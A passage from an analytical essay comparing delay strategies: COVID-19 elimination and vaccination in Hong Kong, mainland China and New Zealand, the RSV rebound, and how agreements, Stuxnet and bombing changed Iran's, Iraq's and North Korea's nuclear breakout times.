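Success at keeping the virus out may have slowed vaccination. In a June 2021 survey, 57 percent of respondents were hesitant about the vaccine or opposed to it, and an old person in a city with almost no cases had little reason to get vaccinated quickly. *Comparison of control and transmission of COVID-19 across epidemic waves* adds that the authorities intended to continue containment whatever the vaccine uptake, which may have made them less urgent about vaccinating old people. Singapore had treated containment as temporary until vulnerable people were vaccinated, and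 it had much lower death rates in its Omicron waves.

The speed of vaccination during the outbreak supports this explanation. Hong Kong gave two doses to 18 percent of people over 80 in the ten months before Omicron, and to another 21 percent in the next three months.

### Mainland China

China kept its controls longest and ended them most abruptly. By November 2022 Omicron was spreading in many cities despite mass testing and large lockdowns. On 7 December the government lifted its controls, in winter and with little warning. Chinese surveillance data suggest that about nine in ten people caught the virus between mid-December and 19 January.

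China's population was better vaccinated than Hong Kong's had been, but not well protected. China's National Health Commission reported in late November that about two-thirds of people over 80 had received two doses and 40 percent had received a booster. The government had not made foreign mRNA vaccines, the type New Zealand relied on, available to its own citizens. Fung and colleagues cite an estimate that two doses of CoronaVac, one of the main Chinese vaccines, lowered the risk of death by 55 percent in people aged 80 and over. Protection also fades over time, and many people had received their doses more than a year earlier.

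Officials confirmed about 81,000 deaths in hospitals up to the end of January. China has not published national death registrations for the period, so researchers have had to estimate both how many people died and how many would have died anyway. The four national estimates that Fung and colleagues reviewed range from 0.71 million to 1.87 million excess deaths.

The highest estimate comes from Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*. They counted obituaries of current and retired staff at two universities in Beijing and one in Harbin, 203 in all for December and January. They extended the result to other provinces using the rise in internet searches for terms such as "crematorium". Because the calculation rests on so few deaths, the range is very wide, from 0.71 million to 4.43 million. University staff are older than the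 general population, which raises the estimate, but also better off, which lowers it.

*Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2023) gives the lowest estimate, based on searches about funerals and mourning. Two other estimates fall between the lowest and the highest: 1.35 million, from a survey that asked families about deaths, and 917,000, from a study of obituaries that covered only city dwellers.

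Most of the gap between Huang and colleagues' estimate of excess deaths and Xiao and colleagues' comes from their figures for total deaths. Huang and colleagues put these at 2.9 million in three months, and Xiao and colleagues at 3.2 million in two. Fung and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the number of deaths each team expected in normal times, 2.2 million for Huang and 1.3 million for Xiao. But those figures also cover three months and two months, and per month they differ by only about a tenth.

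Official death records from parts of Shanghai provide a partial check. Deaths were 154 percent above the expected number in one town and 174 percent above it in one district. Xiao and colleagues had estimated 176 percent for Shanghai as a whole. This supports the upper part of the range, although data from a single rich city can't establish the figure for the whole country.

The government had been warned of deaths on this scale. In May 2022 Chinese researchers had projected about 1.55 million deaths if Omicron spread unchecked, and had set out how the country could open safely in stages. Hong Kong's wave had already shown how deadly Omicron could be for old people without enough protection. China gained ten more months than Hong Kong, but at the end of that time most people over 80 still hadn't had a booster.

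### Rebound in another virus

The same controls held back other infections, which returned when the controls ended. Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) causes severe lung infections mainly in babies, young children and old people. Most children catch it within their first two years. When distancing suppresses it for a winter, the babies born that year aren't exposed to it, and the next epidemic can spread through about two years' worth of children instead of one.

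In 2020 Rachel Baker and colleagues used a model of this build-up to predict large RSV outbreaks in the United States after restrictions ended, most likely peaking in the winter of 2021–22. *Low levels of respiratory syncytial virus activity in Europe* gave a similar warning. By then France had already had its epidemic, at least 12 weeks late and among older children than usual.

The prediction was right about the rebound but less exact about its timing. In England, almost no RSV circulated in the winter of 2020–21, according to *The COVID-19 pandemic in children and young people during 2022–24*. An unprecedented surge followed in summer 2021, and the next winter was quieter than expected. *Differential impact of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions on the epidemiological dynamics* reports another large and early surge across the northern hemisphere in the winter of 2022–23. Rius Peris,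 Vicent Castelló and colleagues later found in *Changes in entire acute bronchiolitis seasons* that both the season and the number of cases in Spain were closer to normal.

For RSV, the delay brought no new protection, because doctors had no vaccine or long-acting antibody for babies in general until after the surges. The restrictions mostly postponed infections, though children who caught the virus at one or two years old instead of in their first months may have been less ill.

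### When delay only postpones deaths

Whether Lipsitch was right to call slowing an epidemic without a vaccine "just delay" depends on a simple product:

deaths = N × z × f

N is the size of the population, z the share who catch the disease and f the share of infected people who die. If z and f are the same when the delay ends, the same number of people die, only later. Elimination leaves nearly everyone susceptible, so it hardly changes z, and almost all its benefit has to come from a lower f. Better treatment can lower f somewhat, and vaccination lowers it much more. In June 2020 a British trial found that one treatment, the cheap steroid dexamethasone, saved lives among the sickest patients.

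If a share c of people are vaccinated and the vaccine removes a share e of the risk of death, f falls by c × e. If two doses remove 90 percent of the risk, f falls by 86 percent with 95 percent coverage, as in New Zealand. With 18 percent coverage, as among the oldest people in Hong Kong, it falls by only 16 percent, and the claim was largely true for them. For people over 80 in mainland China, two-thirds coverage and 55 percent protection would reduce f by a little over a third.

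| Place | Arrival delay | Old people with two doses when the virus spread | Deaths per million afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 22 months | 95% of those 60 and over | About 1,100 from COVID-19 by January 2024 |
| Hong Kong | 22 months | 49% of those 60 and over; 18% of those 80 and over | About 1,840 excess deaths in 2022 |
| Mainland China | 32 months | About two-thirds of those over 80 | About 500 to 1,300 excess deaths in two to three months |

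These death rates are only roughly comparable. New Zealand's rate covers two years, so the gap with Hong Kong is much smaller than it was at the peak. China's rate is lower than expected given its weak protection, partly because a smaller share of its people are over 80.

An extra month of delay therefore had a different value at each stage. In 2020 it mostly postponed deaths by a month. During 2021 it let health workers vaccinate more old people before the virus reached them, which could prevent many deaths. Once most old people had been vaccinated, waiting longer gained little, and without boosters it could do harm as protection faded.

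Huang and colleagues estimate that China had 1.48 million fewer deaths than expected during its 35 months of strict controls, and 767,000 fewer when the wave at the end is included. If Xiao and colleagues are right about that wave, the total becomes roughly 390,000 more deaths than expected. Both totals use the deaths expected without the virus as a baseline, but an uncontrolled epidemic in 2020, before anyone had a vaccine, would very probably have killed far more people.

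Research by Chen and colleagues gives little support to another argument, that most people who died of COVID-19 were so frail that they would have died within a year or two anyway. If they had been that frail, death rates should have dropped well below normal after the pandemic. Of the 34 countries studied, only Greece, Latvia and Poland had a statistically significant drop in 2023 and 2024. The test could miss some of the effect if other causes kept death rates high in those years.

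### The price of staying closed

New Zealand restricted entry from March 2020 to mid-2022. About 230,000 travellers went through its quarantine hotels, but demand far exceeded the number of rooms, and some citizens abroad missed funerals and their parents' last days. Before the pandemic, tourism had contributed almost 10 percent of the economy and employed almost 14 percent of workers, according to *The End of the Elimination Strategy*. Fewer people were screened for cancer, and fewer children had their routine vaccinations. The government created a recovery fund of NZ$60 billion, though the Royal Commission found that about half of it was unrelated to the pandemic.

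Elimination did not cause all of these losses, since countries that did not keep the virus out also had large ones. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* compared 193 jurisdictions in 2020 and 2021. The five with an explicit policy of exclusion or elimination had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected, while the rest had 166.5 more than expected. PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, reports that the same research found no consistent evidence that strict border rules harmed economic growth. However, five jurisdictions are a small sample, and growth figures do not account for the separation of families.

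In Hong Kong, controls or fear of infection may have caused deaths, perhaps by leading people to put off seeing a doctor. Xin and colleagues cite their earlier estimate of 1,800 excess deaths from other diseases in 2020, a year in which COVID-19 killed 181 people there. New Zealand pursued a similar strategy and had fewer deaths than expected that year, so such losses were not inevitable.

Omicron made elimination harder and more damaging for China. In spring 2022 the authorities confined most of Shanghai's 25 million residents to their homes for about two months. China's economy grew by 3 percent that year, below the official target of about 5.5 percent. By then China had vaccines to offer everyone, and giving older people boosters faster could have let it reopen sooner, with fewer deaths.

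## Iran's nuclear breakout time under agreement, sabotage and bombing

Unlike a virus, which spreads on its own, a nuclear weapon requires a government to decide to build it. Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful. US intelligence agencies and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, say that Iran halted a warhead effort in 2003. Other governments have since tried to keep Iran far enough from a bomb that they would have time to respond if it decided to build one. They have used a negotiated agreement, a computer attack and bombing.

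### What breakout time measures

Only about 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind a weapon needs. Centrifuges enrich uranium, or raise that share, by spinning it as a gas at high speed to remove other atoms. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent. Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, which *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts at about 25 kilograms.

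Uranium enriched to 60 percent is much more than two-thirds of the way to the 90 percent used in weapons. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235, and enrichment removes most of the others. If all 7 are kept, about 133 other atoms remain at 5 percent, fewer than 5 at 60 percent and fewer than 1 at 90 percent. By 60 percent, the centrifuges have therefore removed about 988 of the 992 atoms that have to go. Real centrifuges also lose some uranium-235, but fuller calculations also show that nearly all the work comes before 60 percent.

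Breakout time depends on how enriched a state's uranium already is, how much work its centrifuges can do in a day, and how long it would take to set them up. An agreement can remove both uranium and centrifuges. Bombs can wreck centrifuges, which are delicate and need large halls, but Iran keeps its uranium enriched to 60 percent in small canisters that it can move or store in deep tunnels.

A state with enough uranium for a bomb must still turn it into metal and build an explosive device around it. The Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* estimates that this would take Iran months for a crude device, and a year or more for a warhead that a missile could carry. The association favours negotiated limits on weapons and opposed the strikes.

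Estimates of both times start from the day a government decides to build a bomb. A state can spend years two weeks away from having enough material for one, so adding six months to its breakout time delays a bomb by six months only if the state was going to build one.

### Stuxnet

In 2010 computer security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, while showing their operators normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group led by the former UN inspector David Albright, estimated that the attack destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed.

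Accounts differ on how much time this gained. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in the RUSI Journal a year later that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the attack, and that the delay was small at best.

The arithmetic supports Barzashka if the measure is breakout time. Losing a tenth of the centrifuges makes the same work take about a ninth longer. That would add three weeks to a breakout time of six months, and Iran replaced the machines within months. The officials may have been measuring something else, such as how much larger the plant would have become without the attack.

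Stuxnet cost far less than a war, and nobody is known to have died in the attack. But it spread to about 100,000 computers, many outside Iran, where other attackers could study it. IAEA inspectors kept working at Natanz throughout, and their centrifuge counts let analysts estimate the damage.

### A year of breakout time and its price

By 2014 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges. In April of that year, John Kerry, then US secretary of state, told senators that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in about two months. The White House later put the time at two to three months. Neither estimate included the time to build a weapon.

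In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage and sent nearly all its enriched uranium abroad. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, with enrichment capped at 3.67 percent. The Obama administration calculated that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, nine to ten months longer than before.

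The agreement also made other governments more likely to learn of a breakout early. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily, and they monitored the workshops where Iran made centrifuge parts. If Iran had started enriching uranium to weapons grade in its declared plants, other governments could have expected to have most of the one-year breakout time left to respond.

In return, Iran got relief from sanctions. It could sell its oil more freely, and the US Treasury estimated that Iran could use a little over $50 billion of its own money that had been frozen abroad. Critics warned that Iran would spend part of the money on missiles and on armed groups in the region, neither of which the agreement restricted.

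They also objected to the expiry dates. The main limits on centrifuges were to loosen after ten years, and the limits on the uranium stockpile were to end after fifteen. Barack Obama said in an April 2015 interview that breakout time could have shrunk almost to zero by years 13 to 15. The agreement was therefore a way to gain time, and its value depended partly on whether the parties would negotiate a successor before the limits ran out.

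Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement in May 2018, although Iran was complying with it. He reimposed sanctions in the hope that economic pressure would produce a stricter deal. No such deal followed, and talks under Joe Biden to restore the original one also failed.

### The rebound after 2018

Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in February 2023 that the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb had fallen from about 12 months in 2018 to about 12 days. After less than four years outside the limits, Iran was much closer to having enough material for a bomb than it had been before the agreement.

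Iran could rebound this way because its engineers had kept their skills under the agreement, which also allowed them to do limited research on more efficient centrifuges.

Estimating the net gain means guessing what Iran would have done without an agreement. If it had expanded its nuclear program from mid-2015 as quickly as it did from mid-2019, it would have reached the 12-day level in early 2019 instead of early 2023, and the agreement would have gained about four years. But Iran might have expanded more slowly, since it began to enrich to 60 percent partly to put pressure on the countries negotiating with it. Its government might have felt less need for that pressure if there had been no agreement for the United States to leave.

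In February 2021 Iran stopped letting IAEA inspectors into its centrifuge workshops, so the agency could count centrifuges only after Iran had installed them. The Arms Control Association notes that Iran's known production since then exceeds the number it installed, so Iran may have spare machines in storage.

### How far the strikes of June 2025 set Iran back

In the months before the strikes, US intelligence thought Iran could produce the material for one bomb in one to two weeks, according to CSIS. The Arms Control Association put this breakout time at days.

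Estimates of the time to a weapon differed more. CSIS reports that US analysts added at least three months for a deliverable weapon, while Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. Two anonymous sources later told Reuters that US intelligence estimated three to six months for both the material and the weapon (Arab News, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say*, 2026).

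Whether Iran was moving towards a weapon was also in dispute. Since early 2024 Israeli and US agencies had reportedly found signs of computer modelling and experiments that could help Iran build one. In February 2025 they detected scientists exploring a faster, cruder way to do so. The US agencies nevertheless concluded in March that Iran was not building a weapon, although by then it had been able to break out quickly for more than a year.

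Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before US and Iranian negotiators were due to hold a sixth round of talks. Its aircraft struck Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan, and over 12 days Israel killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. The enrichment plant at Fordow had produced about nine-tenths of Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium in the previous quarter. It was deep inside a mountain, and Israel had no bomb that could reach it. On 21 June the United States dropped 12 of its largest conventional bombs on Fordow and also struck Natanz and Isfahan.

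Over the next two weeks officials gave very different accounts of the result, which Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, set side by side:

| Source | Setback | What the estimate referred to |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked report | "maybe a few months" | The nuclear programme |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "many years" | Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons |
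| Tulsi Gabbard, US director of national intelligence | "years" | Rebuilding Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | "matter of months" | Resuming enrichment |
| The Pentagon | "one to two years" | The nuclear programme |

Gabbard and Grossi could both be right, because Iran could enrich uranium again at a small site without first rebuilding three large ones. The Israeli estimate applied only if Iran did not regain access to its nuclear material. The leaked US report was an early, low-confidence judgment. Trump, who said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, rejected it.

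Much of the disagreement is over whether Iran can still reach its enriched uranium. CSIS calculated that Iran could break out in roughly one to three months with access to its stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and in at least 6 to 12 months without it. The Arms Control Association's worst case was weeks, if Iran had already put advanced centrifuges and some of the uranium in a hidden plant. All these estimates cover only the time needed to produce the material for a weapon, not the time needed to build one.

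US intelligence later settled on an estimate that Iran would need nine months to a year to produce the material and build a weapon, up from three to six months before the strikes. The midpoints of these ranges differ by about six months. That gain is close to the lower early claims and far below "many years". It is also smaller than the nine to ten months the 2015 agreement added, although the agreement's figure covers only the time to produce the material.

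### The war since February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, and other senior officials. Trump began the war partly to stop Iran from building a bomb, but according to Arab News, US intelligence still estimated in May that Iran would need nine months to a year to build one.

US forces had mostly attacked Iran's leadership, conventional forces and arms industry. Israel hit some nuclear facilities, including a uranium-processing plant in March. Analysts told Reuters that the 2025 strikes had left few major nuclear targets that either country could easily and safely destroy. Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of Iran's programme, said the enriched uranium was probably in underground sites too deep for US bombs. US officials considered sending troops into the tunnels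 at Isfahan to seize the uranium.

The unchanged estimate is a good sign for those who ordered the 2025 strikes. If Iran had started racing for a bomb right after the strikes, the estimated nine months to a year would have run out between March and June 2026. If it had quietly rebuilt its centrifuges, it should have needed less time. But the estimate may also have stayed the same because analysts had little new information.

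| Date | Enough material for one bomb | Usable weapon, including the material | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | About 2 months | – | John Kerry |
| 2016–2018 | At least 12 months | – | Obama administration |
| February 2023 | About 12 days | – | Colin Kahl |
| Before June 2025 | 1–2 weeks | 3–6 months | US intelligence |
| After June 2025 | 1–3 months with the 60% stockpile; at least 6–12 without | 9–12 months | CSIS for material; US intelligence for a weapon |
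| May 2026 | – | 9–12 months | US intelligence |

The war has done great harm. Iran choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20 percent of the world's oil, causing a global energy crisis. A truce in April did not last. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported in August that the war was also draining US military stocks.

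The war has not produced an agreement either. In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending it, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the IAEA expected to return. By July the fighting had resumed. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reported that US analysts did not expect the strikes to soften Iran's terms.

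### Losing sight of the uranium

Before June 2025 Iran had very little left to do to break out, but inspectors would have seen much of that work. The IAEA regularly visited Natanz and Fordow, and would have noticed if Iran had started enriching to weapons grade there or removed its uranium. After the strikes Iran passed a law that stopped cooperation with the agency. It has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites, mainly the Bushehr nuclear power plant, but never into the bombed ones.

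In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked. That is enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month, as Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) explains, but they have not verified it since the June 2025 strikes. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency cannot establish how much there is now, what form it is in or where it is.

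The agency is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has visited. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit the next day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

This loss of access may have reduced warning time by more than the strikes increased it. Suppose that in early 2025 Iran had needed five months to build a weapon and inspectors had discovered the attempt within one. Other governments would have had four months to respond. If Iran now needs ten months but works at a hidden site, and foreign intelligence agencies discover it only in month eight, those governments would have two. Israeli intelligence has penetrated Iran deeply and might well find out sooner. In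 this example, the strikes would increase warning time only if spies discovered the work within the first six months.

Iran could also trade speed for secrecy by using a small hidden plant. The plant would take longer to produce a bomb's worth of material than Natanz or Fordow would have, but inspectors would not be there to report it. The attempt to slow the programme would then have displaced it to a hidden site. No public evidence shows that Iran has done this, though The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* reported in June 2026 that Western officials saw a greater risk of a covert weapon effort than before the first strikes.

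Iran blames the attacks for the standoff. In November 2026 it told the IAEA that it could not hold talks on monitoring while Trump was threatening its nuclear facilities, and argued that the United States, which sits on the agency's board, could use what inspectors found to choose targets. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied on 19 November that nothing technical was keeping inspectors out, and accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Both sides have a point, since inspection reports would help an attacker and Iran remains legally bound to accept inspections as a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

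UN pressure has not reopened the sites. The 2015 agreement let any of its main parties restore the UN sanctions it had suspended, without a veto by Russia or China. This mechanism, which diplomats call "snapback", was meant to deter a rebound in enrichment like the one that followed 2018. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, but by the time the sanctions returned in late September, Iran had already enriched enough uranium for several bombs and its main plants had been bombed.

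The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations in June 2026, and in September it voted 23 to 3 to report the country to the Security Council. The Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto any action, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

### Force or agreement

Supporters of force can argue that by June 2025 there was no longer a working agreement to protect. Iran was a week or two from having enough material for a bomb, and after five rounds of talks the two sides still disagreed about whether it should be allowed to enrich uranium at all. The strikes then destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Albright thinks the killing of scientists also made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb, because know-how can be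 destroyed even if knowledge can't.

They can also argue that the delay could last longer than six months, because the United States could bomb any new plant. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, has said that Iran would find it harder to protect a rush to a weapon now that it has lost its air defences. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump says U.S. will bomb Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) reports that Trump threatened in July 2026 to bomb the mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz. The Jerusalem Post's *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again* reports that Trump said on 26 November that Iran had been unable to resume work at the bombed sites and that the United States had seen no "real activity" at the mountain. If that is true, the threat may be extending the delay. But Iran cites the threat as its reason for refusing inspections, so inspectors cannot check Trump's claim.

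Under the nuclear agreement, Iran shipped out nearly all of its enriched uranium in 2015, while two bombing campaigns have left about 440 kilograms unaccounted for. The agreement also gave inspectors more access, did not start a war and probably gained more breakout time than the strikes did. But it lasted only as long as both sides wanted it to. The United States left 28 months after the limits took effect, and a later president could leave the next agreement too. Iran has even less reason to trust an American offer after Israel and the United States attacked it during negotiations. Under any new agreement, inspectors would first have to find the missing uranium, and they might never be sure that Iran had declared all of it.

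The choice between them depends heavily on what Iran intended. If its leaders were going to build a bomb soon, even six months could matter a great deal, especially if further strikes could extend the delay. If they were keeping the option open as leverage in negotiations, the strikes delayed a weapon Iran was not building and gave it a stronger motive to build one. The best public evidence from before the strikes supports the second view, since US intelligence judged in March 2025 that Khamenei had not ordered a weapon. Khamenei is now dead, and that judgment is weak evidence of what the new leadership will decide.

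## How delayed weapons programmes in Iraq and North Korea changed route

Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and in 1994 the United States persuaded North Korea to freeze its reactors in return for fuel and new power plants. Iraq and North Korea both went on to pursue uranium enrichment in secret. Nobody outside Iran can yet say whether the attacks of 2025 and 2026 pushed its nuclear work into hidden sites.

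Two materials can fuel a bomb, enriched uranium and plutonium. Plutonium forms when uranium sits in a running reactor, and engineers must then separate it from the spent fuel by a chemical process called reprocessing. Reactors are hard to hide because they are large and give off heat, while a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium can fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

### What the Osirak reactor could have produced

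Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which would have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead agreed in 1975 to supply Osirak, a type of research reactor that sits in a pool of ordinary water and makes plutonium much less efficiently. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic bomb.

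On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in under two minutes, before it had started running. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, said that if Israel had waited, Saddam would have had several bombs within four years at most, according to The Japan Times' *An Israeli strike on Iran would backfire* (2012). *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a CIA assessment, found that the bombs had wrecked the reactor vessel and control room but barely damaged many underground components. The CIA judged that France could rebuild the reactor in one to three years, but France never did.

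For Begin's forecast to be right, the reactor would have had to make far more plutonium than most outside experts thought it could. The political scientist Dan Reiter compares their estimates in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). A very advanced bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and a design Iraq could have built would probably have needed more.

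| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, using only spare positions in the core | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq, in 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7–8 months |
| CIA, with a blanket of uranium around the core | Up to 10 kg | 6 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was more sceptical still, and thought making enough plutonium for one bomb would most likely take 10 to 30 years. All these figures apply only if Iraq could evade inspection, which would have been difficult. French technicians were to work at the reactor until 1989, and IAEA inspectors would have visited every two to four weeks. According to Reiter, making that much plutonium would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the pool some 1,200 times. The CIA said the reactor would also have burned about six loads of French fuel instead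 of three or four. France had promised to stop supplying fuel if it found evidence of misuse.

Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued after the raid that Iraq could make plutonium between inspectors' visits or invent a reason to keep them out. Iraq had shut them out for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout, and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. His case is weaker where he assumes that France would have acted on what its technicians saw. The CIA thought in 1983 that neither France nor Italy, Iraq's other main nuclear supplier, wanted to damage relations with a country that sold them oil and bought their weapons.

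The raid also left Iraq with about 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, a possible shortcut to a bomb, which France had delivered as reactor fuel in 1980. Iraq tried to make a bomb from its reactor fuel before the 1991 Gulf War but failed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*.

### The secret programme after the raid

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer draws on Iraqi sources that became available after the US invasion of 2003, and concludes that the raid on Osirak triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Until then, she argues, Iraq's pursuit of a bomb had been "directionless and disorganized", with no proper organisation or budget. In her account, quoted in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, the attack required a response and refocused Saddam's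 wandering attention, which gave ambitious nuclear scientists their chance to win him over.

Saddam brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom the regime had imprisoned, and in September 1981 put him to work on a secret bomb programme. Reiter reports that the nuclear effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." IAEA inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while work on the bomb continued elsewhere.

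The deception worked. In June 1983, almost two years after the programme began, the CIA still could not identify a weapons programme in Iraq. One of Iraq's methods was electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. The United States had used it in the Second World War and then abandoned it. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* explains that American and Russian experts did not expect anyone to revive such an outdated technique, and that intelligence agencies assumed they would spot any such plant early because it would be large and use a lot of power.

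By August 1990 Iraq also had one working centrifuge and plans to build 1,000. Jafar expected them to be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb. David Albright, the former inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three more each year by 1997.

The sequence of events makes the raid's role in this expansion look more certain than it is. Reiter writes that Saddam had already ordered scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no programme existed. But this account comes from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whose reliability former colleagues and weapons inspectors have questioned. Another Iraqi scientist, Imad Khadduri, told Ynetnews that before the attack they were "only dabbling with some calculations". Iraq was also at war with Iran from September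 1980, which gave it a reason to want a bomb regardless of the raid. Still, the timing of Jafar's return and Saddam's talk of deterring Israel tie the expansion closely to the raid.

### Did the raid still gain time?

Iraq had no bomb by 1991, and Jeremy Tamsett credits the raid on the Osirak reactor for that. In what Reiter considers the best-argued defence of the raid, Tamsett says that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which posed scientific, engineering and supply problems it could not solve in time. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but writes that gross inefficiency also held the programme back.

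Iraq did try to return to plutonium. After talks with France about rebuilding Osirak broke down, it began designing a secret reactor in 1984 or 1985. According to the Federation of American Scientists' nuclear guide, Iraq let the project lapse in 1988, while it was still only a design, because electromagnetic separation had priority for resources. Tamsett takes this as evidence that the raid diverted money from a better route. But Iraq probably designed that reactor only because it had lost Osirak.

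Tamsett's case also depends on Osirak making 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli estimate. If Begin was right, Iraq might have had its first bombs between 1983 and 1985, and the raid gained about a decade. If Iraq had evaded inspection but made only 2 kilograms a year, it could have had enough plutonium for a bomb by the mid-1980s, though it still couldn't have built one. Reiter notes that by 1991 Iraq's scientists had not finished designing the explosive lenses that compress the core, or the device that starts the chain reaction. On that view, Iraq would not have had a bomb by the Gulf War even without the raid.

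If inspectors would have stopped any diversion, the date of an Iraqi bomb without the raid depends on when Iraq would have turned to secret enrichment. Iraq expected enrichment to take 12 or 13 years from September 1981. Had it started in 1985 and worked at the same pace, it would have had the material for a bomb in 1997 or 1998, so the raid would have brought a bomb forward by about four years. The inspection record and the low plutonium estimates make it unlikely that the raid gained much time, but nobody can know when, or whether, Saddam would have begun in earnest.

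Saddam then accidentally ended the programme by invading Kuwait in August 1990. Iraq lost the war that followed, and UN inspectors found and dismantled the enrichment plants. Jeffrey Fields writes in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that without the invasion, Iraq could very possibly have had a nuclear weapon by the mid-to-late 1990s. Other governments had not used whatever time the raid gained to look for the secret programme.

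### The North Korean freeze

North Korea already had a small gas-graphite reactor, the type Iraq had failed to buy. It had run at Yongbyon since 1986, and two much larger ones were under construction. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. When they asked to see more, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In spring 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods containing 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for three to six bombs at 5 to 8 kilograms each. William Perry, then US defense secretary, later said that the United States had been prepared to risk a war to stop the programme, as Matthew Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

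The two governments signed the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea shut down the small reactor and its reprocessing plant and stopped building the large reactors. It kept the fuel rods but sealed them in cans under IAEA monitoring. In return, it was to receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and, by a target date of 2003, two light-water power reactors, which are less convenient for making bombs.

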